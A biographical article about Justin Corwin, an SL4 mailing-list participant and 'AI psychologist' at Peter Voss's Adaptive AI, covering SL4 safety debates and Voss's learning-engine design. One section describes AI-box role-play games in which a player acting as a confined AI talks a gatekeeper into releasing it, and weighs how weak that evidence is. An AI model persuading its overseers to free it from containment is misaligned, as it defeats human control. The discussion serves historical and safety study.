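# Justin Corwin: SL4 participant and researcher at Peter Voss's Adaptive AI

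## Corwin on the SL4 mailing list

Justin Corwin was a programmer who wrote about artificial intelligence on SL4, a 2000s e-mail list on superintelligence and its consequences. He worked for Adaptive A.I. Inc (a2i2), Peter Voss's company for building general intelligence. *Justin Corwin*, an undated Lifeboat Foundation profile, lists his title there as "programmer and AI psychologist". As AI psychologist, he worked mainly on the cognitive side of the system's behaviour.

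People on SL4 hoped for or feared artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could learn and act across many kinds of task rather than only one, such as playing chess. Many of them expected AGI to lead to superintelligence, a mind far beyond the best human minds.

### SL4 and its arguments

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about AI and its dangers, founded the list as an offshoot of Extropians, an older e-mail list for transhumanists (people who want to use technology to overcome human biological limits). A participant's memoir, *my recollection of how this all got started*, explains why. Yudkowsky had argued that most people cannot think coherently about a technology too many "shock levels" above what they already know. These levels ranked future technologies by how startling they were, with level 4 the highest, and the new list was a place to discuss level 4 sensibly.

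Accounts differ on when the SL4 list began. LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong* dates the list, which Yudkowsky created, to "around 2001", which is too late. *Timeline of the rationality community* dates the first e-mail to 6 February 2000, and some of that year's messages survive elsewhere. In *Re: Pointless Re: Eugene's nuclear threat* (2000), an Extropians correspondent pasted an SL4 message of 1 October 2000 in which the AI researcher Ben Goertzel answered someone who had asked whether he worried about runaway AI.

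Members of the list kept returning to the question of whether an AGI would be safe unless its builders made a serious mistake, or dangerous unless they got a great deal right. Yudkowsky argued at length for the second view. The memoirist eventually came to agree with him, and adds that some people never have.

Much of the technical quarrelling was about what sort of system could be made safe. Bill Hibbard thought that machines would have to acquire intelligent behaviour through reinforcement learning, using rewards as brains do. When Goertzel relayed this to the list in October 2002, a member, James Rogers, called it nonsensical. Hibbard (2002), in *Re: New Singularity-relevant book*, agreed that it would be nonsense to say that *intelligence* is learned, but denied having said so. Nearly four years later he was still defending the approach, this time against Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky held that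 it had a problem common to supervised and reinforcement learning in general, and that one could always escape by appealing to some unspecified "different algorithm". Hibbard (2006), in *Re: Two draft papers*, replied that Yudkowsky had not demonstrated a general problem.

Goertzel had said that one could in principle predict emergent behaviour from the parts of a system, but only with an enormous amount of computation. Michael Wilson, another regular, answered in *RE: Is complex emergence necessary for AGI?* (2005) that an AGI needed a certain amount of strong predictability. He said this was his own view and, to a lesser extent, that of Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. A month later, in an exchange with Richard Loosemore, Wilson argued in *Re: Loosemore's Proposal* (2005) that an AGI open to formal verification (mathematical proof that a program meets its specification)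 would resemble ordinary software more than a living thing, and would make better use of existing hardware. Loosemore told him he was missing the point of the entire argument.

Members of both lists also disagreed about how soon any of this would matter. In *Re: fluffy funny or hungry beaver?*, posted to Extropians in June 2002, Hal Finney (2002) complained that Yudkowsky and his opponent both took significant progress in the relatively near future for granted, despite little evidence that AI was on a successful path. His example was Cyc, a long-running project to write common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand, which he described as "massively failing".

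Posting on SL4 stopped as its members moved elsewhere. Yudkowsky had often been exasperated by the reasoning on the list, and after failing to teach members Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, he largely stopped posting to work on AI safety directly. According to LessWrong's account, when that work went more slowly than he wanted, he began teaching the reasoning skills he thought it required. LessWrong launched in 2009, and a later version of the site's history says activity peaked between 2011 and 2013. The cryptographer Wei Dai also moved from SL4 to LessWrong. *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* lists his posts to SL4 from 2002 to 2008 and to LessWrong from 2009.

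### Corwin's arrival

Corwin came to SL4 through the Extropians, as did the list itself. The earliest trace of him is a message quoted by Tymes (2000) in *Re: transitional thinking* on 11 December 2000. In it, Corwin marvelled at the authors, tenured faculty and researchers around him and called himself "a student, certainly, though a poor one". Adrian Tymes still classed him with the intelligentsia.

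A post in Corwin's own name followed on 26 February 2001. Someone on the list had been claiming a posthuman psychology based on a theory called MVT, which held, in Corwin's summary, that information is fundamentally different from physical structure and that a mind needs something non-physical to deal with it. In *I'm really curious*, Corwin (2001) asked what functional difference the theory made to anyone who understood it, and why its proponent wasn't selling the results if it worked. He also guessed that Yudkowsky would object to the idea that consciousness requires "imaginary objects", so he already had some idea of Yudkowsky's views more than a year before his first known post to SL4.

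Corwin's first contact with SL4 material may have been a job advertisement. Voss announced his new company on SL4 in December 2001, and Corwin asked about a position the same evening in *Re: Adaptive Intelligence Inc - Incubation* (Corwin, 2001). But he asked on Extropians, replying to another reader's message with Voss's notice copied underneath, so the enquiry does not show that he subscribed to SL4 at the time.

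Corwin's earliest known SL4 post dates from 19 May 2002. In it he mentions that he has been writing a response to several approaches to AI, and he asks people to comment on the list so that there will be a record. He had therefore joined by spring 2002, and since the post does not read like a newcomer's, he may well have been reading the list for some months before that. All these messages almost certainly came from one person. The Extropians posts of 2001 and the SL4 post of May 2002 share an e-mail address, and the handle "outlawpoet" appears both in that SL4 post and in a 2005 post whose signature links to the website of Voss's company.

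### What Corwin argued

Corwin made his first recorded argument about AI safety in the months before SL4. On 17 February 2002, Yudkowsky complained on Extropians that people were still asking the same questions as in 1999 about Friendly AI, his name for AI designed to be benevolent towards humans. Corwin (2002), in *Re: AI:This is how we do it*, suggested that most people would not bother to fit the idea into their worldview, much as programmers ignore new coding conventions. He added that some had never looked at Yudkowsky's website and others preferred to think about AI without considering goals.

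The most substantial explanation was that Extropians tended to equate Friendly AI with the "SysOp scenario", in which a superintelligence oversees the world roughly as a system operator oversees a computer network. Corwin also disliked that scenario, and admitted to "issues with authority". But he argued that people who rejected the SysOp were rejecting Friendly AI along with it, although one can want an AI to have benevolent goals without wanting it in charge of everything. No reply from Yudkowsky is known.

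By May he had turned from an AI's goals to its upbringing. Corwin (2002), in *AI in &lt;what?&gt;*, asked whether a developing AI needs an explicit environment to perceive and act in, and if so, how detailed it should be. He thought it did, because an AI has to learn to accept input and practise acting and seeing what happens. A mind with only data ports and internet access might struggle to relate to people, because so much of human language is about physical things. An AI that had to extrapolate everything when it first acted in the real world would also be slower and make more mistakes.

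He went further, arguing that richer senses lead to richer thinking. People remember more when they arrange facts in an imagined building. Some generals reportedly could not think strategically sitting down, and a mathematics professor Corwin had known needed his hands to explore a problem in many dimensions. Since there was little data, he proposed a thought experiment about a person born with eyes twice as sharp as normal. The visual part of the brain would get twice the input and so more training. It would learn to draw finer distinctions, and the habit might spread to thinking unrelated to sight.

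The argument depends on its last step, which is also its weakest. Corwin supported it only with the remark that people already use vision-like categories in other areas of thought. People blind from birth are an obvious difficulty, since they reason well without visual input. Corwin acknowledged that the argument was rough, apologised for "anthropomorphism" and "simplistic modelling", and claimed only a "proto-proof of concept".

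The practical part holds up better. Each added sense needs its own machinery, and Corwin accepted that the extra complexity could make a project fail. But he also warned that the software could run as designed and no mind ever develop, because the system had too little to work with. As a compromise, he proposed a simulated or sandboxed world slightly less detailed than our own. In anything much poorer, people would have to deal with the AI through "786432 pixel 2D metaphors" (the pixel count of a 1024-by-768 computer screen), and he suspected that the AI would have trouble correcting this even once it could modify itself. In a world of twelve dimensions, the AI would probably find humans "funny looking". Corwin had asked for comments, but no reply is known.

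Wilson did oppose the third argument. On a smaller list, seedaiwannabees, he had predicted that the first AGI would effectively be the work of "one mad genius", and Corwin carried the discussion over to SL4 on 7 September 2005. Wilson made the prediction because he thought AGI does not divide into modules. On most software projects, a programmer needs to know only how the other parts behave from outside, but he thought everyone working on an AGI would have to understand all of it. His own attempts to design one collaboratively had not worked.

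Corwin (2005), in *Fwd: Introduction TRANSPLANTED from seedaiwannabees*, called the lone inventor a popular theory without any evidence. He could think of nobody who had produced both the innovative theory and the complex final design of any nontrivial part of the modern world. He gave the example of Google, a seemingly simple idea from two graduate students, Larry Page and Sergey Brin. They had not designed the cluster of machines it ran on, its file system, or MapReduce, the software behind its fast responses. They may have seen the need for these systems, but the systems shaped what the company could do in ways they had not planned.

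This only partly answers Wilson, who had already allowed his genius a team to carry out instructions and design "non-core support systems". A file system sounds like one of those, so the disagreement is about what counts as core. Corwin simply asserted that AGI would need several people doing significant work on core functions. He also conceded that AI is more integrated and more centrally planned than most software, which is a good part of what Wilson was saying. Corwin's argument about human limits was stronger, because it doesn't depend on whether the design divides neatly. One person can make conceptual mistakes and get stuck because of them, drift off to more interesting problems, or run out of ideas.

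He also thought a huge organisation, such as an entire Microsoft business unit or a research centre like Xerox's PARC, was neither necessary nor advisable. He said AI would need "a culture" to support its exploration, but left open whether a single company could contain one.

Stephen Reed, who worked at Cycorp, the company behind Cyc, posted the closest thing to a reply about half a day later in a related thread, though nothing shows that he was answering Corwin. Reed (2005), in *Re: Development models*, described a staff of about fifty, half of them programmers, with linguists to handle language and philosophers to put common-sense facts into logical form. Before joining in 1999, he too had hoped that one motivated person could assemble an AGI from published research and open-source parts. Six years at Cycorp had persuaded him that it would take a large integrated team, because a lone inventor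 could get stuck in any one specialty. His account supports Corwin against Wilson, though Reed favored a larger team than Corwin did. But Cyc had been running since the mid-1980s without arriving at AGI, so Reed's experience is good evidence about what it takes to keep a big AI system going but much weaker evidence about how to build the first general one.

### The AI-box games of 2002

Later writers discussed a different post, from July 2002, in which Corwin reported on the AI-box game. In this role-play, one person plays a confined AI and another, the gatekeeper, decides whether to release it, and the two communicate by text chat. Yudkowsky had played it first, to test the assumption that a dangerous AI would be harmless if it could only talk. Corwin reported 26 games, many but not all of which ended in release, according to LessWrong's page on AI boxing.

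Corwin's twenty-six games are weak evidence, though they outnumber Yudkowsky's five. Corwin both played the AI and reported the results. The two men also found their gatekeepers differently. Yudkowsky's came to him, and people who volunteer for such a contest are likely to be confident that they can hold out. Corwin approached his, so he may have drawn people with less at stake in refusing, or less prior interest in the question. The totals don't show how much this difference in recruitment affected the results.

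The rules also differed. Yudkowsky required his gatekeepers to listen for at least two hours, whereas Corwin's games had no time limit. Under the usual rules, the gatekeeper wins by not releasing the AI before time runs out. Without a limit, a refusal is final only when somebody decides to stop, so the person playing the AI has more chances to succeed. For these reasons, it does not make sense to compare the release rate from Corwin's games with the rate from Yudkowsky's, or to average the two. If the report is accurate, it does show that Yudkowsky was not the only person who could win as the AI.

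Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016) cited the post in *The AGI Containment Problem* as a replication of Yudkowsky's result. "Replication" is a generous term, because Corwin reported the series himself, recruited participants differently and set no fixed duration.

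## Work at Adaptive AI under Peter Voss, and afterwards

Peter Voss came to AI from business software. According to an undated Emerj interview, *Commercial AGI is a Catch 22*, he listed his first software company on the Johannesburg Stock Exchange and sold it. He then spent ten years studying intelligence and anything else that might help him build it, from psychology to ethics.

On 10 December 2001 Voss announced that he had started a company to develop and sell a general intelligence engine. In *Adaptive Intelligence Inc*, Voss (2001) sought programmers at every level, including trainees. They needed no experience of AI, because the project "covers totally new territory", but they had to be bright and highly motivated. He offered equity and would take people part-time or working from home. These terms suited Corwin, who was self-taught and asked about a job that evening. By August 2002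 the company had become Adaptive A.I. Inc, or a2i2.

### How the engine was meant to learn

That month Voss published the thinking behind the company in *Essentials of general intelligence* (Voss, 2002), which defined general intelligence as the basic skills, tied to no particular subject, that let a mind acquire knowledge of many subjects. On this view, a program that knows almost nothing may be generally intelligent if it can learn medicine and then something else, but a program full of medical facts is not, however useful it is.

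The system had to learn on its own, from what it sensed and from trying things out. It had to learn in pursuit of goals, which meant ignoring most of the data around it. It also had to fit new knowledge into what it already knew, and adjust when its goals or surroundings changed. Voss admitted that such flexibility makes a system less efficient. If IBM's chess computer Deep Blue had also had to learn language, direct air traffic and diagnose illness, it would not have become champion. At first he aimed for roughly the level of an animal.

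The engine had three parts. Probes let it sense and act, a central network called the cognitive core held everything the engine learned, and a control system ran the network and passed data between it and the probes.

A probe turned its input into a vector, a list of numbers describing features such as size or colour, so similar things produced similar vectors. The core compared each new vector with the patterns it had stored, each of which had its own tolerance for differences. If the vector fell within a pattern's tolerance, the core merged the two, which Voss called "nudging". Otherwise, it could keep the vector as a separate pattern. It deleted patterns that turned out not to matter. The engine could therefore form its own categories without a programmer listing them in advance.

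The core also linked patterns that occurred close together in time or space. Recognising one pattern made related ones easier to recognise, so a blurred shape beside a desk, for example, was more likely to register as a chair. The engine learned actions from a teacher or by random exploration, and reinforcement then strengthened or weakened the connection between a situation and a response. Some of these actions were internal, like redirecting its senses, changing how much detail they took in, or adjusting settings such as its learning rate.

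The company wrote the engine in C#. Voss reported that an ordinary PC with 512 megabytes of memory could process several complex patterns a second against more than a million stored features. He gave this figure for the engine's speed but none for how well it learned, and he kept some of the algorithms secret, so outsiders could not rebuild the engine to check his claims.

### The security monitor

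Voss wanted to test the engine in simulated two-dimensional worlds. In one test, it acts as a security guard watching the video screens and alarm panels of a factory or office. It has to report green when all is normal, yellow for a minor or familiar disturbance, and red for a major or unknown one.

The engine first scans the site at several levels of detail while nothing is wrong, and stores the results as green without anyone having to label them. A trainer then shows it some examples of yellow. It gets no examples of red, because anything that matches neither green nor yellow counts as red.

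On duty, the engine first scans at low resolution. Suppose the trainer has taught it that a cat in the yard counts as yellow. At low resolution, a cat and a crouching burglar may both appear as a new dark blob. That is enough to rule out green but not to choose between yellow and red, so the engine has to learn to look again in more detail. It then finds that the cat matches a stored yellow pattern within tolerance, but the burglar matches nothing, so it reports the burglar as red. Voss also required the engine to adapt to a completely different site just by watching it.

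In another test, the engine controlled a movable eye that obeyed spoken commands and named at least a hundred objects. In a third, it steered a creature through a maze of helpful and harmful things. Voss conceded that programs had done all this many times before, but it would be new for one engine to do it without anyone programming it for the task.

That is a reasonable test of generality, but somebody still had to choose which features the probes measured, and a good choice can make it much easier for the engine to tell a cat from a burglar. Voss also presented the tests as criteria, without reporting how the engine scored on them.

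### Why Voss called it the direct path

A general learner can acquire special skills, as people do, but a chess program cannot become a general learner. Voss concluded that engineers who started with the general problem would have to solve it only once. The system would then acquire most of its abilities through teaching and experience. Eventually it would understand its own design well enough to improve it, so Voss called the engine a "Seed AI".

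To save effort, he put off language and formal logic, which he thought were elaborations of abilities that animals already have. He pointed to how small the differences are between humans and other higher animals. He saw no need for robots if a simulated world would do. He did not want to evolve a mind in software, because artificial evolution needs a score to improve on and nobody has a single score for general intelligence. He also did not want to copy the brain, on the grounds that building a plane is much easier than reverse-engineering a bird.

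Voss cut down the senses too, citing Helen Keller and Stephen Hawking as evidence that a person can be highly intelligent without full sight, hearing or movement. Three months earlier, Corwin had argued nearly the opposite on SL4, claiming that richer senses lead to richer thinking. Voss's examples do not settle the matter, because Hawking grew up able-bodied and Keller could see and hear until she was nineteen months old. Even afterwards, Keller had touch and a physical world to explore, which is far more than a two-dimensional simulation offers. Both men agreed that an AI needs an environment to perceive and act in, and that a virtual one might do. It is unknown whether Corwin changed his mind about the senses after joining Voss.

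Voss offered what he admitted was a caricature to explain why others were not following a path he considered so direct. Of the people working in AI, he wrote, 80% do not believe in general intelligence. Of those who do, 80% think human-level AI is impossible or a very long way off. Of the remainder, 80% work on narrow projects for commercial or academic reasons, and 80% of those still left have a poor conceptual framework. That leaves about one researcher in 600. The caricature flatters Voss and makes little allowance for the possibility that some of the doubters had good reasons.

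Voss answered an objection from embodied cognitive science, which studies intelligence as something an agent does in its surroundings. He placed his own work in this field, but most others in it thought that every agent belongs to an ecological niche and that its intelligence is specific to the problems found there. If they were right, there was no general core to build, and a2i2 could at best build an engine suited to its own toy worlds.

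Voss wrote his reply with Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind. They pointed out that humans deal with a wide range of problems far outside anything that could be called our niche. This is a good answer to the claim that all intelligence is niche-bound, but it gives less support to a2i2's plan, which also required that a small set of abilities working together be enough. Human breadth might instead come from a great many specialised abilities, together with what people learn from one another through language, which Voss had left for later.

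Voss's insistence on learning through the senses also made him skeptical of two other projects. He doubted that Cyc's database of common-sense facts would give a computer much intelligence, and asked whether facts about cats and dogs mean anything to a machine that has never encountered an animal. Ben Goertzel's Novamente was closer to his own aims, but he thought its hand-coded reasoning would have the same problem. Goertzel still co-edited the book in which Voss's *Essentials of General Intelligence* (2007) finally appeared.

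Voss had advised against the approach that produced the most general AI systems of later years. Companies built these systems by training very large neural networks on text using back-propagation, a method that adjusts a network to reduce its errors. In 2002 Voss had complained that the field concentrated too heavily on this method, because it is poorly suited to learning a little at a time. He did not later concede the point. In *Concepts is All You Need* (2023), Voss and Jovanović acknowledged "fantastic breakthroughs" such as ChatGPT, but maintained that the field had made little demonstrable progress towards AGI in some twenty years. That claim was already hard to defend when ChatGPT could attempt almost any task that a user described in words, and it has become harder to defend since.

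Voss said little about safety, the question that divided SL4. He expected the engine to redesign itself one day, but in 2002 he proposed no safeguards and mentioned people who feared AGI only when explaining why so few worked on it. In Reason (2007), he spoke about the benefits of superintelligent AI, while the transhumanist James Hughes warned of what a rogue one might do on the internet. No record shows whether Corwin, who had defended the idea of Friendly AI on the Extropians list, took up the subject at work.

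### From research to engineering

The company spent its first three years on research and prototypes. LA Futurists' *This Friday* (2004) advertised a talk by Voss that July as a progress report on the direct path. In April 2005, Tas Dienes advertised on SL4 for a chief technical officer. Dienes (2005) wrote in *Job* that a2i2 had recently begun full-scale development under a multi-year plan. The new officer would hire and manage up to 20 or 30 engineers and scientists. The engine would stay general, and the company would build commercial products on it.

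Five months later, Corwin argued on SL4 against the lone inventor, a view that fits well with a team of 20 or 30. He may have reached it independently, but it was also the company's plan, and his signature linked to a2i2's website.

Voss had foreseen a risk in selling the engine. In 2002 he warned that commercial considerations sometimes hijack an AGI project. He later told Emerj that writing human knowledge into a system by hand is always a quicker and cheaper way to get good results, so a company with customers to satisfy drifts away from generality.

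### Corwin's job

Corwin's profile on the Lifeboat Foundation website places the company in this second phase, an "intense engineering/development phase" after the change of 2005. The profile was probably written between 2005 and 2008, because Futurism's *AGI Innovations secures $4 Million in Funding to develop AGI* dates a2i2's first completed engine to 2008. The profile describes that engine as "probably the first" of its kind, repeating Voss's 2001 announcement almost word for word. This description reflects the company's ambition and is not evidence of what the engine could do.

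The profile contains the only known description of Corwin's work there, and it gives only his title, his focus on the system's cognitive side, and his background. He was self-taught, with special attention to educational psychology, decision theory, cognitive science and knowledge representation (the study of how computers can store knowledge). He knew Python, C and C#, so he could work in the engine's language.

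Voss used the title "AI psychologist" for more than one person. The Lifeboat Foundation's biography of Voss credits a team of "AI psychologists and engineers" with improving the engine at his next company. Corwin's day-to-day work is not on record, though the design suggests what the job might have involved.

When an engine learns its behaviour, a programmer cannot always find a fault by reading the code, because the cause may be in the engine's experience. If the security monitor reported red for every cat, it might have seen too few cats, its tolerances might be too tight, or it might never have learned to look closely. Somebody has to work out which, then decide what to teach it next. Educational psychology would have been useful for that, but this is an inference. No known source names a component that Corwin built or an experiment he ran, and no colleague's account of him is known.

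His dates at a2i2 are also missing. He could have joined at almost any time between his December 2001 enquiry and his September 2005 SL4 post. The profile shows only that he was there at some point after the 2005 change.

Corwin also gave an interview to the Immortality Institute (ImmInst), an organisation devoted to extending human life. The interview is no longer easy to find, so this account omits any views on AI he expressed in it. He kept a personal blog as outlawpoet (2006), where entries from that December discuss films and the dangers of inherited wealth rather than AI.

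### After a2i2

In 2008 Voss launched the Smart Action Company to sell a2i2's technology for automating call centres. He told Futurism that this work "essentially halted" the AGI research. He left in 2013 to resume that research at a new company, AGI Innovations, and later ran Aigo.ai, which sold a chatbot to businesses such as 1-800-Flowers, according to Intel's InTechnology podcast. In *The Secret is Out*, Voss says that the commercial versions brought in more than $100 million in revenue and that he returned to pure AGI development in late 2024.

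It is not known whether Corwin stayed for any of this. He has no known later work clearly connected to a2i2, SL4 or Voss. In one copy of his profile, the Lifeboat Foundation lists him under "Advisory Memorial Board", its heading for members who have died.
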